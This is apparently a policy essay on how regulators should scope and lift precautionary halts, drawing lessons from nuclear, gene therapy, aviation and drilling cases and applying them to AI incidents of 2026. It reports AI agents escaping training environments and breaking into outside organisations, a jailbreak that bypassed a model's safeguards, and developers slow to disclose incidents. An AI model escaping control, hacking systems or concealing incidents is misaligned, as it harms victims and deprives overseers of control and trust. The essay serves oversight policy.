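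Grouping reactors by make suited the equipment fault but was too narrow for the human failings. The president's commission on the accident mostly blamed poor operator training, confusing control rooms and complacent regulation, which were not limited to one make of reactor. The NRC dealt with those problems by sending instructions to the other plants while they kept running. It also stopped issuing new operating licences until February 1980, regardless of who had designed the reactor. This was less disruptive than stopping existing plants because nobody was relying on electricity from the new ones yet.

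### Gene therapy with retroviruses, 2003

In August 2002, French doctors found a leukaemia-like disease in a three-year-old boy whom they had treated for X-linked SCID, an inherited disorder that leaves a child with almost no immune system. They had used a retrovirus, which inserts its genes into a cell's DNA, to carry a working gene into his blood stem cells. That October, according to CBS News, US and French scientists stopped gene therapy experiments for SCID, including three in the United States.

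Science (2003) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned on December 20 of a second case in the same trial. In January, the FDA extended its halt to about 27 more US trials, which targeted other diseases but also used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells. BioWorld reported that the order stopped these trials from enrolling new patients.

After one case, doctors could still blame chance or something peculiar to the disease being treated, but a second made the method the more likely cause. A retrovirus inserts its genes at unpredictable places. In both boys, it had landed near a gene that can cause leukaemia when switched on, and the same could happen in patients with other diseases.

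Later results mostly supported the wider class, defined by method. Five of the 20 children treated for X-linked SCID in Paris and London developed leukaemia, as did seven of ten patients in a later German trial for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, a different immune disorder. But similar treatment for ADA deficiency, another form of SCID, has caused very few cancers. The original class, defined by disease, therefore covered a fairly safe treatment and missed some dangerous ones. The wider class also covered somewhat too much, but nobody could have known in 2003 which trials to leave out.

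### Door plugs on the 737 MAX 9, 2024

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The next day the FAA grounded 737-9s with the same type of plug until airlines had inspected them. The order covered 171 aircraft worldwide. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) counted 144 of them on the US register.

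Investigators later found that four bolts had been missing from the plug since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing workers had opened the plug so that a supplier's staff could replace damaged rivets, and someone had closed it without putting the bolts back. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), states that all the other aircraft inspected had all four bolts in place. The inspections did find other defects, such as loose bolts, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog says Boeing door plug blowout likely involved missing bolts* (2024).

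In hindsight, the grounding was much too wide. Ideally, it would have covered only aircraft whose plugs Boeing had opened in its factory, which was rare. Boeing's rules required workers to file a record whenever they removed a part that had already passed inspection. But nobody had filed one for this plug, so the FAA couldn't have trusted those records to identify other aircraft with the same problem and had to ground every aircraft that might have it.

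The FAA was less strict with an older model, the 737-900ER, which has an identical plug design, and let it keep flying. FAA's *Boeing 737-900ER Mid-Cabin Door Plug Inspection* (2024) recommended that airlines inspect the bolts and noted that some had already found problems with them. The missing bolts were a factory mistake, and the 900ERs had all been in service long enough that airlines should have opened and inspected their plugs at least once during normal maintenance, so these aircraft were less likely to have the same fault.

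The FAA separately refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Airlines' bolt checks could not correct the way the factory kept track of bolts, which only Boeing could fix.

### Possible classes of AI developer

All the customers of a single testing contractor would be easy to halt. In late July 2026, a regulator with the power to demand the client list of the contractor Irregular could have halted every test in Irregular's environments. This would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google without interrupting any training, and the developers could have continued testing elsewhere. But it wouldn't have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI ran those tests itself.

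A halt on "training runs with live internet access" would have missed OpenAI's September run, which was supposed to be offline. A regulator would do better to define the class by what a model could reach if one control failed. The halt could then cover every run in which a model can execute code on a machine with any network route to the outside, even a filtered one. That might include most tool-using training at the leading developers, so the halt could be nearly industry-wide. However, a developer could resume training once it removed the route, without waiting for anyone to establish why models try to escape.

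Halting every model above a tested capability level makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what models can do. The FAA can count the bolts on a plane, but capability is harder to compare because developers use different tests and allow their models different tools and amounts of time. Some tests have also become too easy to show differences between the strongest models. A model still in training has no score until someone tests it, so it might pass the threshold unnoticed.

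A regulator could instead use the amount of computing that went into a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers can count calculations fairly easily, but newer models often do more with the same number, so the threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to capability. For a halt after an incident, it would probably be better for one outside body to give every developer's strongest models the same test. The regulator should set the cut-off somewhat below the score of the model that caused the incident, since test scores are imprecise.

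A regulator could draw any of these classes quickly only if developers already kept the right records:

| Class | Records needed to identify its members |
|---|---|
| Customers of one testing contractor | The contractor and any subcontractors for each test, with dates and the models tested |
| Runs with a possible route to the internet | The tools, network connections and filtering software for each run, including software versions |
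| Models above a capability level | Test scores, the tools and time allowed, and which earlier model each one came from |

The Boeing case suggests that software should create these records automatically, since workers who skip a procedure may also skip the form that would reveal it. The records also need to last. Boeing kept its factory's security video for only 30 days, so it had deleted any footage of the work on the plug long before the accident. In AI, Anthropic's January 2026 incident didn't come to light until August, by which time a developer that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

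### Fixed dates and restart tests

A fixed end date works well when the reason for the halt will last a known time, for example if clean-up ships will be busy for three months. Otherwise any date is a guess, as it was for the 2010 drilling halt in the Gulf of Mexico.

On January 12, 2024, the FAA declined to approve Boeing's inspection instructions until airlines had tried the plug inspection on 40 aircraft and it had seen the results (FAA, 2024). It approved a more thorough procedure on January 24, and each aircraft could fly again once it had passed the inspection. By January 31, airlines had inspected all but four of the 171 aircraft.

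The 40 trial inspections could show whether the instructions worked, but they couldn't clear the rest of the fleet. Suppose three of the 171 aircraft had missing bolts, and the FAA picked 40 at random. The chance of missing all three would be

(131/171) × (130/170) × (129/169) ≈ 0.45

Even if ten aircraft were faulty, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The FAA was therefore right to require inspecting every aircraft, especially since it originally estimated that each inspection would take no more than about eight hours of work. This is a reason not to let all AI developers restart because a few have passed. A sample is more informative if the operators all use identical equipment, but a fault caused by one worker's mistake can be present at any of them.

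A restart test also depends on a correct diagnosis of the cause. GE's replacement bolts met BSEE's condition in 2013 because they had received the right heat treatment. If excessive hardness was part of the cause, rigs resumed work with some of the original danger still present.

It matters who applies the test for restarting. BSEE accepted certificates from independent experts, so it could let many rigs restart without inspecting each one itself. OpenAI, by contrast, judged its own restart in 2026.

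Once there is a test, the regulator can release operators one at a time, as federal scientists did with the vaccine manufacturers in 1955. Operators then have a reason to fix their problems quickly, and the regulator can learn from the first restarts before allowing more. But an unlucky or unpopular operator can wait a very long time. Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 was off for refuelling when Unit 2 melted. The NRC kept Unit 1 shut for six and a half years while it held hearings on the management's competence, cheating by operators on their licensing exams, and corrosion in the steam generators. These problems were serious, but some arose only after the shutdown began.

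To keep a halt from continuing by default, a regulator can combine a test for restarting with a review date. The halt then lapses on that date unless the regulator gives its reasons again for continuing it.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several embarrassing lapses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. It also revealed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly strain of bird flu and sent it to another laboratory. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

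None of these lapses involved gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the lapses made it harder to assume that an enhanced virus would never escape from a laboratory. On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily transmitted through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

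The pause was a class halt on a method. Its only connection to the summer's lapses was that people in any laboratory can make mistakes. The CDC dealt with its own lapses more directly. It stopped its high-security laboratories from sending out samples, then checked each laboratory's procedures before letting it resume.

The gain-of-function pause had no such test. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy on funding this research, so a laboratory could not earn an early restart by showing that it was safe. A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process for risky projects on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after more than three years. Laboratories spent the last 19 months waiting mainly for officials to turn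 the board's recommendations into a procedure.

The delay had some benefits. The new process required reviewers to weigh a project's risks and benefits before it received money, as critics of the research had wanted. In 2018 the department used it to approve two bird flu projects of the kind that had started the argument. But the government could have set up the review much sooner, or let laboratories apply for individual approval while it worked on the general policy.

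The US government soon had to make exceptions to the pause. MERS, which kills about a third of the people known to have caught it, was spreading in Saudi Arabia. Ordinary mice don't catch the virus, so researchers were adapting it to infect them to test drugs and vaccines. That made the virus more harmful to a mammal, so the work fell within the pause. The rules allowed an exemption if the head of the funding agency decided the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. A regulator that has to exempt almost half of a class has probably defined the class too broadly.

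### Exempting work that reduces danger

Exemptions are easier to police when they depend on how the part fails rather than on the operator's purpose. The FAA's 2024 order let airlines apply to fly a grounded aircraft with the cabin unpressurised. Without a pressure difference, little could push the plug out, so airlines could fly aircraft to their inspection sites without the FAA having to judge anyone's motives. Chevron similarly kept its drillships busy during the bolt replacements by giving them work that didn't need the affected connectors.

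A dangerous activity can be justified when it would reduce a specific danger and there is no good alternative. BP's relief wells in 2010 were one example. Another came in February 2003, when an NIH advisory committee recommended allowing gene therapy for children with X-linked SCID if a transplant had failed or they had no suitable donor. Those children would probably die without treatment, so a risk of leukaemia was worth taking.

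A regulator that halts AI work after an incident could safely exempt many activities that can't trigger the same failure mechanism. Developers could keep fixing software flaws, reviewing old transcripts and doing alignment research on weaker models. They could also study the model that caused the incident on a machine with no outside connection.

An exemption for "safety research" in general would be much easier to abuse. A developer could argue that training a stronger model would help it find flaws or supervise other models, and this might be true. Before exempting such a run, a regulator should ask what danger it would reduce, why a weaker model wouldn't do, and what would stop the model from getting out. Hacking tests are a harder case, because developers need them to check their repairs. The regulator could let these tests resume early in a physically isolated environment, supervised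 by someone who can stop them.

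## Who should bear the cost of a halt

A regulator that halts a whole class of operators will stop some that turn out to be safe, however carefully it defines the class. In 2024, airlines lost weeks of flying with grounded Boeing jets that turned out to have all their bolts. Alaska Airlines recovered about $160 million from Boeing, which had sold it the aircraft. Companies that lost work in the 2010 drilling halt had no comparable contract with BP, and a court rejected the claims of the six companies it took up as test cases.

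Arguments about who should pay tend to appeal to one of four principles:

- The operator that caused the accident should pay for what follows.
- A regulator should treat operators with the same hazard alike.
- A halt should not punish operators that took more care.
- Companies that profit from a risky activity should share the cost of checking it.

A regulator usually can't follow all of these, though they all sound reasonable. For example, treating operators with the same hazard alike means stopping a careful company along with a careless one if both bought the same faulty part.

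### Precaution and punishment

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote of punishment that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Nobody would apply that rule to blowout preventers, because it would mean leaving ten defective ones in use to avoid idling one that works.

It is unjust to punish an operator for something it didn't do, but a precaution responds to danger, and an operator can be dangerous without having done anything wrong. For example, a careful airline may have a badly built plane. An airline can avoid a precautionary halt by showing that its planes don't have the defect, but not by showing that it has always been careful.

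The regulator still owes an innocent operator a halt no longer or wider than the danger requires, and an early chance to clear itself. Whether it also owes the operator compensation is more debatable. The engineers who complained in 2010 that the drilling halt would punish responsible companies had a much stronger case once BP had sealed its well and the clean-up ships were free. A halt starts to resemble a punishment when it continues after an operator has shown it doesn't have the problem.

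A restart test could also reward care, because a company that has maintained its equipment and kept good records will probably pass sooner than the others. Nobody would have to guess in advance which companies are careful. Exempting companies with good reputations would be risky, since the Deepwater Horizon had passed its inspections too.

### Whether rivals can keep each other careful

Some people defend burdening a whole group on purpose. Daryl Levinson, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known case for this in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argued that even if group members deserve no blame for what one of them did, they may be well placed to identify, watch and control those who might do harm, and that threatening them all gives them a reason to do so. Medieval English villages used such a system, called frankpledge, in which men belonged to small groups that had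 to produce any member accused of a crime or pay a fine.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that developers will look after each other's safety if one company's accident stops them all. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of one another, and any accident halts all five. The chance of a halt is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of an accident, and any accident halts all five, each faces about a 41% chance of a halt. A developer that halves its own risk lowers this only to about 38%. If an accident halted only the developer that had it, halving its risk would cut its chance of a halt from 10% to 5%. The industry-wide rule therefore gives a developer less reason to improve its own safety, unless it can also improve its rivals' safety. If all five halved their risks, the chance of an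 industry-wide halt would fall to about 23%.

AI developers can monitor each other to some extent. Anyone can test a model that is for sale, and researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led to the June order. But developers can't see inside each other's training runs, where OpenAI's September escape happened. They have even less control over each other. A villager could hand over a neighbour, but one developer can't make another fix its network filter. Cloud companies have more influence, because they could refuse to host a developer's models.

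After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants using teams that include staff from other utilities. But these utilities had far fewer commercial secrets to protect from each other than AI developers do, because most had regional monopolies.

The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement make a theoretical argument that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm can discourage monitoring within it. The threat of a severe industry-wide halt might work even less well, because rival developers can't watch each other nearly as easily as people within one firm can.

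Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, complain that most writing on collective liability stresses the benefits of mutual monitoring and neglects the harm to innocent people. In their model of criminal punishment, fines only transfer money, while prison uses up resources. They find that when punishment uses up resources, it is worth spending money to narrow down the suspects before punishing anyone. A halt is more like prison than a fine, because nobody gains from an idle rig. A shared charge after an accident would probably get developers to watch each other with less waste than a shared halt would, so an industry-wide halt has to be justified as a precaution.

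### Who paid for the 2010 halt

The Obama administration thought BP should pay the wages that rig workers lost during the drilling halt. Its press secretary, Robert Gibbs, reasoned that "the moratorium is a result of the accident that BP caused". BP denied any legal duty to pay, but in June 2010 it promised $100 million for rig workers as a "gesture of good will". This money was separate from the $20 billion that BP had set aside for victims of the spill, according to Driver (2010), in *BP to set aside $100 million for unemployed rig workers*.

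A Louisiana charity offered grants of $3,000 to $30,000 to people who had worked on the 33 affected rigs, and expected up to 9,000 applicants. Claims Journal's *Not Many Applicants for BP Gulf Rig Worker Fund* (2010) reported that only 356 had applied with nine days left. If all of them had received the maximum, the total would have been under $11 million. Many employers had kept their crews on, so much of the loss had fallen on the employers, who weren't eligible for the grants. The charity planned to offer the remaining money to people who supported the rigs, such as supply-boat crews.

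BP's 2012 settlement with most private claimants, which had cost it $12.4 billion by early 2016, left out losses from the halt, so businesses had to go to court to seek compensation for them. Six companies brought test cases. One, Black Elk, had a share in three planned wells and said it had to keep paying its part of the daily hire for a rig that couldn't drill them. Another, Seahawk Drilling, which went bankrupt in 2011, put its losses at $174.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *BP Avoids Lawsuits Over Oil Drilling Ban That Followed Gulf Spill* (2016). A third, Bisso Marine, did salvage and diving work mostly in less than 300 feet of water, where the deepwater halt didn't apply.

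Judge Carl Barbier dismissed all six cases on March 10, 2016. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the responsible company pay for losses that "result from" a spill or the threat of one. In his *Order & Reasons* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016), Barbier accepted that the government would not have halted drilling without BP's blowout. But he found that the companies' losses came from the perceived danger of other wells, for which BP was not responsible. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a court let a concrete business pursue a claim for work it lost when the Coast Guard closed part of a river after a spill. That closure was part of cleaning up the defendant's own oil.

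The companies had a better argument on one point. Part of the government's reason for the halt was that BP's spill was using the clean-up equipment everyone else relied on. Barbier answered in a footnote that the worry was still about spills from other wells. That is true, but BP had left the other operators without a clean-up plan. If BP owed them anything in fairness, it was for the weeks when they could have drilled had the equipment been free. The companies appealed, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Responsible Party under OPA not responsible for damages*.

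### Should the operator that had the accident pay for everyone?

Barbier cited the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell, who had argued that BP should not pay for the halt whether or not the halt was a good idea. *Should BP Be Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium* (Shavell, 2011) begins with how damages affect precautions. A device that lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5% prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying for anything less than that. A driller that must pay for all the harm it does will pay up to $5 million for the device. If an accident would instead cost the driller $150 million, it would pay up to $7.5 million, more than the device is worth. It might also give up some drilling that was worthwhile despite the risk.

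Shavell thinks that if the halt prevented more harm than it cost, society was better off with it, and billing BP would mean charging it extra for having prompted something useful. If the halt cost more than the harm it prevented, he thinks the government made the mistake, and billing BP would remove one of the government's reasons to avoid such mistakes.

This argument is sound if an operator pays for all the harm it does. But a company that could cause more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful, and an extra charge would give it more. BP survived a bill of about $65 billion, but an AI developer might cause an accident that it could not pay for.

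Allan Kanner, who represented Louisiana in litigation over the spill, takes the opposite view. In *More Than Seals and Sea Otters* (2017), he argues that Congress wrote the Act to compensate people widely and allowed a responsible company only three defences: an act of God, an act of war, or the act of a third party. He adds that BP had recognised in its 2009 risk documents that a disaster could lead to new laws. That is a fair reply to the claim in the Becker-Posner Blog (2010) that BP could hardly have expected to owe wages lost to a halt.

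Kanner is less convincing when he relies on the "polluter pays" principle. He quotes the OECD's version, under which polluters bear the cost of measures that authorities order to prevent and control pollution. But a halt on another company's well is a measure against that company's possible pollution. On this reading, each driller, including BP, would pay for its own precautions.

The same division would work reasonably well in AI. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the developer would pay the victims and the investigators and bear the cost of its own idle computers. Its rivals would pay to check their own systems. Suppliers and customers didn't create the risk and have the best claim to help from others.

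### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The 2010 halt may have been unfair to operators that didn't have the same fault as BP. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic may have been unfair in the opposite way, by stopping one developer over a weakness its rivals shared.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such uses, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

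The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It covered only foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own products faced interruptions, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that switching to another model might require new compliance checks. Older Anthropic models stayed available, which limited the disruption.

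Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests.

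Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists as tested could do the same.

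If those results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but they don't quite settle whether the jailbreak was dangerous. The same gap in the safeguards matters more on a stronger model because it could expose more powerful abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special hacking abilities, but it ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake. It had just filed to sell shares to the public and had recently been valued at $965 billion.

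The government has given its reasons only in outline. It feared that hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require them to. He declined to say whether the warning had come from Jassy. Bloomberg published the order on June 16, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited military-intelligence uses without explaining which ones the models made possible. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

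Because so little was on the record, people guessed at the motive. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kessler made the punishment theory harder to dismiss when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before releasing a model. That describes a deterrent, but he said it weeks after the order, so it is weak evidence of why Commerce acted in June.

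The government could have treated developers alike by testing Amazon's technique on other companies' models too and measuring how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would give a low capability score to a jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models can already do. This test is sensible, but a regulator should be wary of letting developers write it alone.

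The order halted the release of two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training others, so the episode is weak evidence of what a training halt would cost. After a training incident, it would be harder to tell whether developers were being treated equally. Anthropic could run the same test on its rivals' models because they were on sale, but it can't test a rival's model that is still in training.

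### Compensation, insurance and a levy

Insurance is poorly suited to covering blameless operators' losses from a halt, although it would be the simplest way to protect them. Ordinary business-interruption policies usually pay only after physical damage, which a halt would not cause. An insurer could write a special policy, but in an industry-wide halt every customer would claim at the same time, and there are only a few frontier developers to share the loss.

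A levy could spread the cost over time instead. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil Spill Catastrophes*, proposed making an oil company strictly liable for a spill up to the limit of its assets and insurance, and charging it a yearly tax for the expected damage beyond that. In the US nuclear industry, if an accident's damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the country's reactors can owe more than $150 million per reactor towards the victims' claims. Both schemes pay for harm from accidents, but a regulator could use a similar levy to pay for inspections and some of the losses from a halt.

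Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs each of five developers $50 million a week, and that four of them pass their checks but must wait two more weeks for permission to restart. Compensating those four for the wait would cost $400 million. If that happened once every five years, a levy on all five developers would need to raise $80 million a year, or $16 million from each. The regulator could charge more to developers with larger training runs or worse safety records.

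The fund should not pay for the time before an operator passes its check, or the operator would have less reason to hurry. Shavell's reasoning suggests that the government should pay for any wait after the check out of its own budget, since it alone decides how long that wait lasts. But an agency that must pay for its halts may hesitate to order one when it should, so it would be safer for the levy to cover the first few weeks of the wait and the government to cover only the delay after that.

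## How the scope of a halt affects incident reporting

Nobody can order a halt until they know there has been an incident. An oil company can't hide a large spill for long, but an AI developer might be able to hide a break-in, since even the victims may not notice it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported of Anthropic's break-in. Regulators will often depend on the developer to report the incident, and what the developer expects to happen afterwards will affect whether it does.

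### What a developer loses by reporting

In an invented example, developers A and B are competitors. A discovers that one of its models escaped during a test, and nobody outside the company knows. If A reports the escape, the regulator orders a halt, which costs each developer it covers $100 million in idle work. A developer that stops while its rival continues also loses $60 million of business to that rival.

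| Who has to stop | Effect on A if it reports | Effect on B if A reports | If A stays silent and nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | −$160 million | +$60 million | No change for either |
| Both | −$100 million | −$100 million | No change for either |

If company A has a safety incident, it loses by reporting it whether the halt applies to A alone or to the whole industry. But it loses less under an industry-wide halt, because its competitor, company B, also has to stop and can't take A's customers. An industry-wide halt is therefore better for disclosure if A is the only company that could ever reveal the incident.

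The scope of a halt affects B's interests more than A's. When only A has to stop, B gains from the news, so if a new employee or a shared contractor tells B about the escape, B has a good reason to tell the regulator. When both have to stop, B loses $100 million if the news gets out, so it has a reason to help A keep quiet. B also has less reason to search its own logs, since anything it finds could stop it too.

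### Making silence cost more than reporting

Silence is a gamble, because the incident may come out anyway. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people will report their own violations. In their model, an authority investigates people with probability p and fines violators an amount s. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller fine, r, and avoids investigation. People who care only about their average cost will confess if

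r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets the penalty for confessing equal to the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught, all violators confess. Breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, because violators still pay the same on average. The authority also saves the cost of investigating them.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that A's escape is discovered even if A does not report it, and that A would then face the same halt plus a fine for concealment. If only A has to stop, the fine must be at least $373 million before A would rather report, since 0.3 × (160 + 373) is about 160. If both have to stop, $233 million is enough. But the chance of discovery may depend on the rule. If B's willingness to inform on A raises it to 50% when only A has to stop, the fine needed falls to $160 million, and the single-operator halt becomes the better rule for encouraging disclosure.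 Such an increase is plausible for tests run by a contractor that works for several developers, but less so for a training run inside one company.

Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts offered in practice for confessing were often too small. They also argued that the discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence, so a company that admits an incident only after a journalist asks about it should get little credit. Even a generous discount won't persuade every company, because some underestimate their chance of being caught, some don't realise they have broken a rule, and some know that discovery is unlikely.

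Applying this to halts is a problem because a regulator can set a fine at whatever level encourages reporting, but the length of a halt should depend on the danger. Letting a developer restart early because it reported honestly would not fix its network filter.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

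The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is meant to spread such warnings. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years.

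The aviation reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report mistakes when it is safe to do so, though not how many crashes this has prevented. It protects individuals, whereas a halt affects companies. A similar system for AI could still let every developer check for a reported fault without revealing which developer found it. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so rivals might easily guess who filed the report. Anonymity is also a problem when an incident involves a break-in at a real organisation, because the victim needs to know who was responsible.

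### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees) describes how US nuclear utilities came to inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in December 1979. The title comes from an industry leader's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that after Three Mile Island, utilities feared another accident anywhere could close all their plants, because electricity could be generated in other ways.

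The institute reviews each plant about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Once a year it gathers the utilities' chief executives and shows them every company's score, from one (the best) to five, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment".

At first the institute sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that the inspectors worded them very tactfully because chief executives were nervous about the risks of blunt reports. The institute then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and the institute's chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions became more candid. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* notes that the institute still shares lessons about operating procedures publicly.

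The utilities therefore lacked the incentive for silence shown in the table above. Although an accident might close every plant, they could report a fault to the institute without closing any. If each report had stopped all the country's reactors, utilities would probably have told the institute very little.

The institute can't shut a plant itself. Taylor and Wolak recount its long dispute with the owner of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose managers would not enforce its standards. After repeated inspections failed to fix the problem, an industry panel criticised the company's leaders so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement. The board was also under pressure from a single-operator halt, because the NRC had already shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. Industry observers nonetheless often cite the case as the first proof of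 the institute's power.

Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, thought other industries would struggle to copy the institute, partly because utilities had little competition, few secrets and nearly identical technology. Only the last of these conditions comes close to holding for AI developers.

### Whether such bodies improve safety

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. According to the industry's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most plants later had none. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) found in *Learning by Accident?* that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and that it fell most at the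 plants where it had been highest.

It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. The NRC changed its oversight at about the same time, and later a smaller number of companies took over the plants and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Every US nuclear utility belongs to the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

In the chemical industry, only some companies joined a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66. The higher estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making companies more likely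 to join. If the pressure also made companies more careful generally, that estimate is too high.

In 2005 the programme began requiring members to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less financial harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This could happen without plants becoming safer. Overall, the evidence suggests that these bodies can reduce accidents, but not reliably or by a known amount.

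### How the 2026 incidents came out

Google had known about Gemini's three break-ins since late July, but it confirmed them in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The company had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported that Google also said the affected companies had been notified.

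An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health-spending statistics on June 18. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on September 10, in an email to a department's generic address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman that this had taken "way too long", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22. The government has opened an inquiry, which will also examine why Australia's own security agencies missed the breach.

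Outsiders found some events first. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, and told the Canadian government about them on September 28. Ortutay notes that Transluce could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Outside evaluators can evidently find attacks that leave traces on public websites, but they may not know whose agents were responsible.

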